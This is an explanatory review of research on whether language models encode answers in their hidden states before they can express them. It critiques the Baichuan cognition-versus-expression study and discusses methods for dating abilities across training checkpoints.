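# Whether language models understand before they can answer: comprehension and expression across training

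## What it means for a model to understand before it can answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most of what people know about its abilities comes from its answers, which are indirect evidence because the network can compute the information needed to answer a question correctly and still give the wrong answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations* that comprehension develops first, while the model learns from raw text, and expression later, while developers turn it into an assistant. They drew this account from two models in the Baichuan family. Comprehension here (their term is "cognitive capability") means the information carried by the network's internal activity, and expression means the ability to output the right words. Neither term implies anything about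 experience.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, can contain information that does not reach its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave it 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the problems, and in the rest a single edit, usually a flipped negation, meant that it no longer did. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. But a simple classifier given the numbers inside the network separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. That score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

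Some of the 0.96 score has little to do with logic. A classifier still reached 0.82 with the premises removed, presumably because many of the spoiled conclusions sound odd. But when the edit only swapped who did what to whom, leaving a sensible sentence with the same words, the score fell to 0.59 without the premises and was still 0.92 with them. So the network had computed something about whether the conclusion followed, even though its answers didn't show it.

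### From text to answer

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model chooses the next token using only the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt.

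The output layer makes that choice possible. It holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying the hidden state and the token's row entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is called a logit:

logit of a token = hidden state · row for that token

The model then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives a probability for every token. A higher logit always means a higher probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

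Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1). If the output layer's row for "are" is (1, 0), the logit for "are" is 2. If the row for "is" is (0.5, 1.5), its logit is 2.5, and the model prefers the wrong verb. If further training changes the row for "is" to (0.5, 0.5), its logit drops to 1.5 and the model prefers "are", although the hidden state has not changed. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this with the same prompt in Pythia-1B, an open research model. A hidden state from early in training favored "is" with the output layer from that same point, but "are" with the output layer from the end of training.

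He et al. call information "available" once a simple classifier can recover it from the hidden state, and "natively expressed" once the model's output layer scores the correct answer above the alternatives. The readout is the whole step from hidden states to an answer, and the output layer is its last part.

Qwen3-0.6B answers YES to a yes-or-no question when its YES logit is higher than its NO logit, and NO when it is lower. Villuri and colleagues found that the YES logit minus the NO logit was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with a score of 0.89. But the difference was always above zero, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fixed higher value, with no other change to the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information about validity was therefore present in the logits, but the answers didn't reflect it because the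 cutoff was too low.

### Probes and steering

The classifier in that experiment is a probe. To build one, researchers run the model on examples whose labels they know, save the hidden states, and fit weights that predict the labels from them. They then test the weights on examples they held back. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, as a row of the output layer does. But researchers fit the probe to one property, while training has to fit the output row to every text in which its token might appear. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

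Steering tests whether a model uses a given direction in its hidden-state space to answer. Researchers push the hidden state along that direction as the model runs and check whether the answer changes. If a push toward "valid" turns NO into YES, the direction has some influence on the answer.

Good probing results do not guarantee that interventions will work. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B that distinguished hazardous clinical cases from benign ones with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. Methods that intervene on the model's internals could not correct the errors. The paper reports the difference as a 53-point gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first measures how well the probe ranks cases, and the second measures how many hazardous cases pass whatever threshold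 the written answers imply. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had a ranking score of 0.89 but an accuracy of 50% from the same logits. There is surely a gap in the clinical case too, but its size depends on the threshold.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is by far the longest stage. It adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable at every position in a very large body of text. Many developers follow this with mid-training, which continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more selective mixture of text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 3,896 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, and follows its mid-training for up to 50 billion more.

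The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training changes that, typically in this order:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts.
- Preference optimization shows it pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The most common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO.
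- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own responses and strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that developers train on human judgments. The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers used a program because code could check the answer to every prompt in the training data, so they did not need a reward model, which would have added noise. Yan and colleagues studied an older sequence of pretraining, SFT and RLHF, without a separate preference optimization stage.

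A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Researchers can test the staged account by putting the same questions to checkpoints from different points in a model's training. The developers of Instella-MoE released a checkpoint from every major stage, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026): pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, SFT, DPO and RL. Companies that offer a model only through an interface usually don't publish the base version, so outsiders can't tell whether a behavior is an effect of post-training or a peculiarity of that model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives this as its reason for using three open model families with a checkpoint at each of four stages, from base model to final release.

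### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine can fail a test for superficial reasons. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call such reasons task demands, a term from child psychology for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

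The obvious precedent is children, who understand many words before they can say them. *Early lexical development* (Benedict, 1979) found that eight infants understood 50 words at about 13 months and produced 50 at about 18 months. Part of the reason may be that choosing the right word is harder when speaking. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* (D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child taking a comprehension test usually picks from a few pictures, while a child naming an object has to find one word among all the words they know.

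Children can also produce a construction correctly before they understand it. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020), in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, tested Dutch children on sentences such as "the car is pushing the cow". Three-year-olds put subject and object in the right order in 92% of their own sentences, but when they heard such a sentence, they picked the matching picture from a pair only 70% of the time. For two-year-olds the figures were 81% and 54%, though only five of them said enough to count in the production test. The children tended to interpret the animal as the one pushing, whatever the word order. They showed no better understanding in a task that only tracked their gaze, so the demands of pointing probably do not explain the result.

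Scoring can also make comprehension appear to come before production. An influential experiment from 1963 found that children understand grammatical contrasts better than they produce them. Fernald (1972), in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, showed that the experiment's scoring rules inflated the errors in production. When he repeated it without those rules, the difference was no longer significant. The questionnaire that D'Souza and colleagues used has a milder version of this problem. It counts a word as produced only if the child also understands it, so production can never exceed comprehension.

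The analogy between language models and children is limited. A child listens for months before saying a word, and hearing and speaking develop along partly separate paths. A language model is trained to produce the next token from the first step of pretraining, and it gets better at reading only by getting better at that. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, make the same point about the finished model, which processes a prompt and writes a reply through one mechanism. Infant development therefore gives no reason to expect models to understand before they can answer. Hu and Frank compare children and models, but they say explicitly that they do not treat a small model as a model of a young child.

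### Three claims in one account

The staged account combines three claims that need separate evidence. The order claim is that a model encodes what an answer requires before it can give that answer. The stage claim is that a model develops comprehension mainly in pretraining and expression mainly in post-training. The ceiling claim is that what a model encodes limits how well it can answer.

Three invented models show how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Each model takes a test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of a probe, and the second is the accuracy of the model's answers.

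| | Early pretraining | End of pretraining | End of post-training | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 / 25 | 85 / 83 | 85 / 92 | Order |
| Model B | 25 / 40 | 70 / 40 | 70 / 75 | Stage |
| Model C | 25 / 25 | 30 / 30 | 90 / 90 | Ceiling |

Model A encodes the answers well before it gives them, but it learns to give them during pretraining, and its answers eventually become more accurate than the probe's. Model B gives its first correct answers by completing stock phrases, before the probe detects any encoding of them. It then develops all of its encoding during pretraining and does most of its improving at answering afterwards, as the stage claim requires. Model C is tested on a subject that hardly appears in its pretraining text. It learns the facts and how to state them at the same time, during fine-tuning, and its answers are never more accurate than the probe's.

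Model B is the most strained of the three. If the stage claim is right, and most encoding comes in one stage and most expression in the next, then encoding must come first for a good share of the questions, and the order claim can fail only for the rest. But encoding can come before expression without the two falling into separate stages. He and colleagues found that, around the first 1% of pretraining, Pythia's hidden states carried information about whether a subject was singular or plural before its outputs showed it. This supports the order claim but not the stage claim.

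The Qwen3 results are more direct evidence against the stage claim. Villuri and colleagues also tested base models on their logic problems. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model already answered YES to nearly everything, and post-training did not fix this. The 4-billion-parameter base model answered 91.4% correctly without post-training. This is only one synthetic task, but on it expression depended far more on model size than on the stage of training.

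The claim that what a model encodes sets a ceiling on how well it can answer is partly true by construction. When a model answers with a single token, the last hidden state fixes the logits, so the answer cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks. The claim can be tested only when a particular probe is used to measure what the model encodes, and a model can outperform a weak probe. Written reasoning loosens the limit further, because every token the model writes gives it another pass through the network. When Qwen3-0.6B could reason at length before answering, its accuracy on the logic problems rose to 90.2%. Before it had written any reasoning, the best cutoff on its logits reached 81% and the probe reached 89.8%.

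## The Baichuan study that separated cognition from expression

Yan and colleagues presented the staged account at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They worked at Baichuan, a company that trains language models, and had access to checkpoints that outsiders mostly cannot get. They followed two models through pretraining on up to 3.2 trillion tokens. Baichuan-7B has 7 billion parameters and anyone can download it, while Baichuan-33B has 33 billion and is closed. The post-training runs they describe all start from the 33B model, so most of the study's evidence on the later stages comes from one closed model.

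The Baichuan study makes all three claims and attributes most of the growth in expression to supervised fine-tuning. According to the study, cognition is "primarily established during the Pretraining stage" and "sets the upper boundary" for expression. These claims all rest on two accuracy scores, one for cognition and one for expression.

### How the study scored cognition

One of the test questions asks which technology was developed most recently: the cellular telephone, the television, the refrigerator or the airplane. To score cognition, Yan and colleagues turned each question into four separate prompts, one per option. Each prompt gives the question and a single answer, asks the model to consider whether the answer is correct, and ends with "Directly answer correct or wrong:". They ignored whatever the model would have written next and used only the hidden state at the last token. The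 procedure then runs as follows:

1. Collect these hidden states for every question-option pair in a training set, at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the states vary most.
3. Use the known answers to decide which end of that direction means "correct".
4. For each test question, project the four hidden states onto the direction and choose the option that lies furthest toward the "correct" end.
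5. Compute the test accuracy at every layer and keep the highest.

If the states at one layer are c₁, c₂ and so on, with mean c̄, the first principal component is the unit vector *v* that maximizes the sum of (*v* · (cᵢ − c̄))². Suppose the four options for the technology question project to 1.9, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.8, and high values mean "correct". The method then chooses the cellular telephone, which has the highest value. It needs no cutoff between correct and wrong, because it only compares the four options with each other.

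The direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with correctness, since hidden states also vary with the topic and length of a question. The method comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which also reads the last token's state after a prompt about a concept and fits a linear model to it. According to a survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the original version finds the principal component of *differences* between states. Subtracting the state for one answer from the state for another answer to the same question removes much of what they share, such as the topic. Yan and colleagues describe using the states themselves, which does not remove the topic.

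Their scores are far above chance, so the direction must track correctness anyway. This is probably because the prompt stops just where the model would write "correct" or "wrong", and the hidden states at that point should differ a good deal in which of the two words they favor. If so, the cognition score partly measures the model's own judgment of each option, read from the hidden state before the model writes it. The natural control would be to subtract the logit for "wrong" from the logit for "correct" on the same four prompts and choose the option with the largest difference. The study doesn't report this comparison, so we can't tell how much of what the cognition score measures is missing from the model's output and how much is already there.

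### How it scored expression

To measure expression, the researchers gave the model one prompt with all four numbered options, followed by "Choose only one answer directly." They scored its written reply as right or wrong.

The two scores therefore differ in the task the model performs as well as in where the researchers looked for the answer. For the cognition score, the model makes a simple judgment about each of the four options in a separate pass. For the expression score, it gets one prompt and has to compare the options, match its choice to a label and reply in a usable form. A model that has the relevant knowledge can fail at any of these steps.

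Random sampling lowers the expression score further, but it doesn't affect the cognition score, which comes from choosing the largest of four projections. Yan and colleagues list a temperature of 1.2 for direct replies. The temperature divides every logit before they are converted to probabilities, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model gives the right option a probability of 60% and each wrong one 13.3%, always picking the most probable token would make it right every time, while sampling at temperature 1.2 would make it right about 54% of the time.

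### What developed when

Both models began with a cognition score of about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Scores rose quickly, then leveled off after about 1.5 trillion training tokens for Baichuan-7B and 2.4 trillion for Baichuan-33B. The smaller model ended with a lower score. The location of the information also changed. After 700 billion tokens, the 33B model's best layer for the harder science questions was the 26th of 60. By 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly the last 30 layers did about equally well.

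Yan and colleagues next fine-tuned the 33B model from its 3.0-trillion-token checkpoint for four epochs of a million tokens each. They then applied RLHF to the model from the fourth epoch. They tested the resulting models on five sets of questions: an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), everyday concepts (CommonSenseQA), general knowledge and reasoning (OpenbookQA), and reading comprehension from English exams for Chinese students (RACE). Each cell below gives the expression score, then the cognition score, both in percent.

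| | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 65.9 / 78.6 | 71.0 / 78.6 | 76.5 / 78.9 | 78.3 / 82.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 / 92.4 | 84.0 / 92.0 | 88.2 / 93.0 | 87.9 / 92.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 54.6 / 77.0 | 55.6 / 76.3 | 66.0 / 77.4 | 66.8 / 77.2 |
| OpenbookQA | 53.5 / 75.2 | 60.0 / 74.8 | 63.5 / 74.0 | 61.5 / 73.2 |
| RACE | 68.7 / 79.4 | 73.2 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 77.0 / 80.1 |

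The RACE figures have a problem, discussed below. On the other four sets, expression rose by 7 to 11 points between the second and fourth epochs, while cognition moved by 1.2 points at most. This is the best evidence in the study for the stage claim. Four million tokens is about a millionth of what the model had already been trained on, and seems unlikely to have taught it much science. The result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and alignment teaches which format to use. RLHF changed expression little on these four sets, by between −2.0 and +1.8 points.

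Yan and colleagues also measured the share of questions on which two consecutive checkpoints gave different results under the cognition score. This share fell steadily during pretraining, rose when fine-tuning began, fell again, and rose slightly after RLHF. So post-training altered the hidden states in ways that affected particular answers, but the average stayed stable because the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

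### What the base model could not do

The replies to the technology question partly show what the expression score measures. At 2.4 trillion tokens, the base model responded with rambling advice about clicking the mouse and trying other possibilities. At 3.0 trillion, it wrote more exam questions, about the Incas and about hunter-gatherers. It did not choose an answer either time. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the model dated cellular phones to the 1980s and airplanes to the early 20th century, and then chose the airplane. One epoch later, it answered "A. cellular telephone".

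The base model fails because it doesn't do the task at all. It follows an exam question with more exam questions, which is a reasonable continuation. The mistake after the third epoch is more interesting because the model wrote down the dates it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. A low expression score doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

Another measure in the study avoids the first problem. Yan and colleagues ran both base models through a standard evaluation program that uses cloze scoring. The program computes the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option and takes the most probable option as the answer, so the model doesn't have to follow instructions or write anything. Accuracy on this measure also rose during pretraining, in a curve shaped much like the cognition curve but lower.

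They treat this curve as further evidence of growing cognition. But cloze scoring uses only the model's output probabilities, and a model that assigns more and more probability to the right answer's text is increasingly expressing it. On this measure, a good part of expression developed in pretraining, alongside cognition. Fine-tuning clearly added the ability to reply to a multiple-choice question with a choice, which supports only a much narrower version of the stage claim.

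### Choosing the best layer on the test questions

Keeping the highest accuracy among 60 layers also inflates the cognition score, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the layer using separate questions. The effect is probably small for the finished 33B model, because the study found that 55% of the layers form a plateau with similar accuracy, so picking the best of them adds little.

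The choice of layer can matter far more in other models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), subtitled "Mostly Not", also used a direction in the hidden states to choose answers to ARC-Challenge questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from 24.0% to 58.0% depending on the layer. Only one of the four layers tested beat the model's output probabilities, which gave 37.7%.

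Layers that score well by chance cannot explain the 22-point gap on CommonSenseQA after the second epoch, but they could explain the 2.4-point gap on ARC-Challenge after the fourth, which is about seven of 300 questions.

### Does cognition limit expression?

In the RACE row, expression after the fourth epoch is 78.94% and cognition is 74.00%. If correct, these figures contradict the ceiling claim, and Yan and colleagues don't comment on them. The same figures appear in the body of the paper and in its appendix, but they are probably wrong because they don't fit another number in the same row.

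That number is the share of questions on which the two scores would agree, with both right or both wrong, if they were statistically independent. For an expression accuracy *e* and a cognition accuracy *c*:

expected agreement = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *c*)

The paper prints a different formula, 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*), which is the chance that at least one of the two is right. But its numbers match the formula above to within 0.001 in 18 of the 20 rows. One of the two exceptions is RACE after the fourth epoch, where accuracies of 78.94% and 74.00% would give 0.639 but the paper has 0.656. Changing 74.00 to 77.00 gives 0.656.

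The formula treats *e* and *c* alike, so it can't show which score was higher. If expression was 77.00% and cognition 78.94%, the row matches those around it and is consistent with the ceiling claim. If a single digit is wrong and the columns are in the right order, expression was still almost two points higher. The RACE row after RLHF fails the same check, since the formula gives 0.663 and the printed value is 0.641. Neither row is reliable enough to count for or against the claim.

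The intact rows raise a different difficulty, because the direct reply was sometimes right when the cognition method was wrong. After the second epoch, the two methods disagreed on 27.7% of RACE questions, and cognition was ahead by 10.7 points. These figures imply that only the cognition method was right on 19.2% of questions, and only the direct reply on 8.5%. After the third epoch, the direct reply alone was right on 10.5%.

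After the third epoch, the cognition method got 21% of the questions wrong, and the model's own reply was correct on half of those. Guessing would give a quarter, so luck explains only some of these cases. The replies therefore used information that the cognition score missed, which means the score cannot be an upper limit on individual questions. Any limit it sets applies to averages, and may reflect this particular way of reading hidden states more than what the model encodes.

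Such cases are rarer with a better probe, but they still occur. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a query calls for, and compared their predictions with the model's own classification of the same queries. The probes were right on 94.0% of queries and the model on 68.0%. The model was right where the probes were wrong on only 3.6% of queries, but that is more than half of the 6.0% that the probes got wrong.

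Yan and colleagues also support the ceiling claim with a correlation. On RACE after the second epoch, the two scores agreed on 72.3% of questions, compared with the 61.0% expected if they were independent. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that one score limits the other. It would probably appear between any two competent methods, or even two unrelated models, because hard questions tend to be hard for all of them.

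### The classifier and the direct answers on HalluQA

The study's largest gap between cognition and expression is on HalluQA, a set of Chinese questions designed to provoke false answers. Yan and colleagues measured cognition differently here, by training a linear support vector machine to separate correct from incorrect question-answer pairs using the model's hidden states. To measure expression, they had the model answer the questions and compared its answers with the reference answers.

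| | Base model | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Direct answers | 6.1 | 49.3 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 56.3 |

The 81-point gap in the base model is less dramatic than it looks because the two rows measure different tasks. The classifier labels a given answer as correct or incorrect, so random guessing would be right about half the time if the two are equally common. The model has to produce an answer itself, which has no comparable baseline from guessing.

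The rise in the second row is also hard to interpret. The developers put HalluQA's training questions into the fine-tuning data, so the model may have learned facts or tricks for this kind of question along with the format. The paper also lists only 63 test questions, so the five points gained in RLHF correspond to about three of them. The table does support the claims that a linear classifier could already separate correct from incorrect answers before post-training, and that post-training didn't improve this.

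To explain the gap, Yan and colleagues propose that hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than tokens do, and that the first part of the network does its job better than the last part. They call this a theorem but support it with the HalluQA experiment instead of a proof, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis.

### The output layer

If the last part of the network is responsible, fine-tuning should change it. To test this, Yan and colleagues averaged the final hidden state for each HalluQA prompt over a series of Baichuan-33B checkpoints, then fed that average to each checkpoint's output layer, so that only the output layer varied. They measured how much the resulting probabilities differed from one checkpoint to the next using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Per million tokens of training, the probabilities changed more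 during fine-tuning and RLHF than during late pretraining.

The rate of change is measured per million tokens, but fine-tuning lasted only 4 million tokens, while the stretch of pretraining from 2.4 to 3.0 trillion tokens lasted 600 billion. If changes simply added up, the output layer could change 100,000 times faster during fine-tuning and still change less overall. A high rate would also be expected whenever training switches to a new kind of text. The divergence doesn't show whether the new probabilities favor correct answers, and the fine-tuning data contained questions from the same set as the prompts.

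The study's layer-by-layer results suggest that the output layer is only part of the explanation. On ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, the base model's cognition score dropped noticeably in the last layer and post-training repaired the drop, so post-training must also have changed something before the output layer. He and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the output layer came to match a probe during pretraining.

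### Few-shot prompts and eight attempts

The last experiments tested ways to raise expression without further training. Putting two worked examples before the question helped. There was a smaller gain from adding a "magical" sentence that told the model to think step by step, take a deep breath and remember how important the task was for human society. Since the examples show what a reply should look like, this again suggests that much of the base model's difficulty was with format. However, the few-shot prompt also labeled the options with letters instead of the standard prompt's numbers, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

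When the model answered each question eight times and received credit if any answer was correct, expression matched cognition. Yan and colleagues took this as a hint that cognition is the upper limit on expression.

But the questions have only four options. A program that knows nothing and picks at random misses the right one with probability 0.75 each time, so its chance of hitting it at least once in eight attempts is

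1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

That is higher than every cognition score in the table of five question sets except those for ARC-Easy. A real model's score from guessing can be lower, because its attempts resemble each other and a base model often names no option at all. But even if only half of the replies named an option at random and the rest were useless, at least one of eight attempts would be correct on 66% of questions. Matching a cognition score of 75% or 80% in this way therefore shows very little. A majority vote over the eight replies would have been more informative, because it doesn't raise the score from random guessing.

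Repeated sampling is more informative when the answers are open-ended. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 9% of the questions, a classifier on the model's hidden states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it.

### Later evidence

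Nobody appears to have repeated the Baichuan experiment, and only the company could repeat it on the 33B model. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) partially checked the method by rerunning the original principal-component procedure on Llama 2 base models with the same five question sets. Its results were within half a point of the published ones on CommonSenseQA and both ARC sets, but on RACE the largest model scored 62.7%, compared with 72.1% originally. The method therefore works on base models, though its RACE scores are the least dependable.

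Gekhman and colleagues used a control that the Baichuan study lacks. They scored the same candidate answers from hidden states and from output probabilities, including the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Scores from hidden states ranked the answers better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. So a gap between encoding and expression can remain even when both are measured on the same answers. All three models had already been through post-training, which evidently had not closed the gap.

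The stage claim has held up less well. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the Pythia models, which have no post-training. Probes could recover the relevant information almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint tested, while the largest model's output scores rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.91 over the rest of pretraining. Expression therefore developed later than encoding, but still during pretraining. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the closest later test of what post-training adds, compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training fixed several models' answers about whether negated statements were true, which probes could already detect, but on average it made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text.

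## How researchers date two abilities during training

When Xun found that encoding came before expression in the Pythia models, the finding rested on a separate timeline for each ability. Researchers build and compare such timelines in four steps:

1. Choose checkpoints from a training run.
2. Measure both abilities at each checkpoint on the same questions, for example with a probe and with the model's own answers.
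3. Define an onset, the point in training from which an ability counts as present.
4. Compare the two onsets, preferably in several runs.

Reasonable people can make different choices at each step, and some of those choices change which ability seems to come first.

### Choosing checkpoints and an onset rule

Researchers can't date an ability more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows. Pythia's developers saved each model 154 times: before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. If an ability is missing at step 5,000 and present at step 6,000, it appeared somewhere in between. If two abilities appear in the same gap, their order is unknown. Xun tested eight checkpoints, the first at step 1,000. The probes were already almost perfect at that step, so the information became available earlier, but the study can't show when.

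The simplest rule dates the onset to the first checkpoint where the score passes a threshold. This works badly when scores go down as well as up. In Xun's data, the output score of Pythia-1B was 0.647 at step 1,000, fell to 0.475 at step 2,000, and did not rise above 0.6 again until step 32,000. With a threshold of 0.6, the simplest rule gives an onset of step 1,000, while a rule that requires the score to stay above 0.6 for three checkpoints in a row gives step 32,000. He et al. used a similarly strict rule to date when word categories became decodable from the output layer. They required accuracy to stay at or above 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its value before training, for three successive checkpoints.

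The accuracy threshold used to date an ability can be absolute, such as 50%, or relative, such as half of the model's best score, and the choice can reverse the order of two abilities. Suppose that, after a correction for guessing, a probe's accuracy rises steadily from zero to 90% over the whole of training, while the accuracy of the model's answers rises steadily from zero to 40% in the first quarter and stays there. With an absolute threshold of 50%, the probe reaches the threshold a little past halfway through training and the answers never do. With a relative threshold of half of each measure's best score, the answers reach it at one eighth of training and the probe at the halfway point.

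### Ninety-one tasks across model families

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which is that different models learn skills in much the same order during pretraining, and learn simple skills before the combinations built from them. To test it, they wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that mostly chain simple ones together. One composite task is to translate "hello" into Spanish and reverse the letters, which gives "aloh". To date the abilities, they ran these tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families.

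The main comparison covers ten models and counts a task as acquired once a model reaches 80% accuracy. The rank correlation between two models is 1 if both acquired the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81, and the lowest value was 0.64. Copying came first in almost every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came near the end.

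That agreement depends on the absolute threshold. When Liu and colleagues used relative thresholds, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. This seems right, since a model that never gets past 10% would count as having the skill at 5%. Still, the lower correlations mean that the shared order applies to when models become good at a task, not when they start to improve at it.

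Some of the test sets are very small. The three basic logic tasks have 12 questions each, mostly true or false. A model that guessed independently at each of 20 checkpoints would have about a one-in-three chance of passing 80%, which takes ten correct answers, at least once. Flukes like this don't explain the overall pattern, because the average correlation was still 0.79 when a task had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

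The evidence that simple tasks are learned before their combinations is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task had its onset no earlier than either of its two simple tasks. In 19 cases it came before one of them, and in three before both. Answer length may partly explain the exceptions. Translating "hello" into French means producing all of "bonjour", but a composite task that asks only for the first letter of the translation needs just "b". All three cases in which the composite came before both simple tasks involve the first-letter task.

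A bigger limitation of the study as a test of the order claim is that it dates only answers. Liu and colleagues extracted a representation of each task from the hidden states and used these to predict, with some success, how accuracy on composite tasks would develop. But they built the representations only from prompts that the model answered correctly. To find out whether encoding comes first, they would have to probe the model on the same tasks at checkpoints where it still fails them.

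### One skill with two dates

Even with a good onset rule, a single skill can look like two if the tests score it differently. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises linearly from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If *t* is the fraction of training completed, accuracy on one-token answers is *t*. A five-token answer is correct only if all five tokens are, so if the tokens are independent, accuracy on those answers is *t*⁵.

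One-token answers reach 50% accuracy halfway through training, when five-token answers are right only 3% of the time. Five-token answers don't reach 50% until *t* = 0.5^(1/5), or 87% of the way through. A researcher who used the short answers to measure comprehension and the long ones to measure expression would conclude that comprehension came first by more than a third of training, even though both measures depend on a single skill that improves at a constant rate.

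The size of the false gap also depends on the threshold:

| Threshold for onset | One-token answer | Five-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% accuracy | 10% of training | 63% of training |
| 50% accuracy | 50% of training | 87% of training |
| 90% accuracy | 90% of training | 98% of training |

Different levels of guessing have a similar effect. Suppose a model knows a growing share of the answers, from none at the start to all at the end, and guesses the rest. On true-or-false questions it passes 60% when it knows a fifth of the answers. On questions with four options it needs to know 47%. A true-or-false probe would therefore seem to be well ahead of four-option answers, even if both drew on the same knowledge. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling each score so that guessing is 0 and perfect is 1:

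corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Answer length has no equally simple correction. The better solution is to use answers of the same length in both tests, or to compare the correct answer with one specific alternative, as He and colleagues did.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The five-token example comes from an argument about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. They showed that accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly per-token accuracy to the power *L*. If per-token accuracy rises smoothly with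 model size, accuracy on the whole answer therefore stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The tokens of an answer aren't independent, as they acknowledged, but the approximation matched the published curves fairly well.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are measured, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Counting the number of wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer made the sudden improvement gradual. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit when the correct option had the highest probability and none otherwise.

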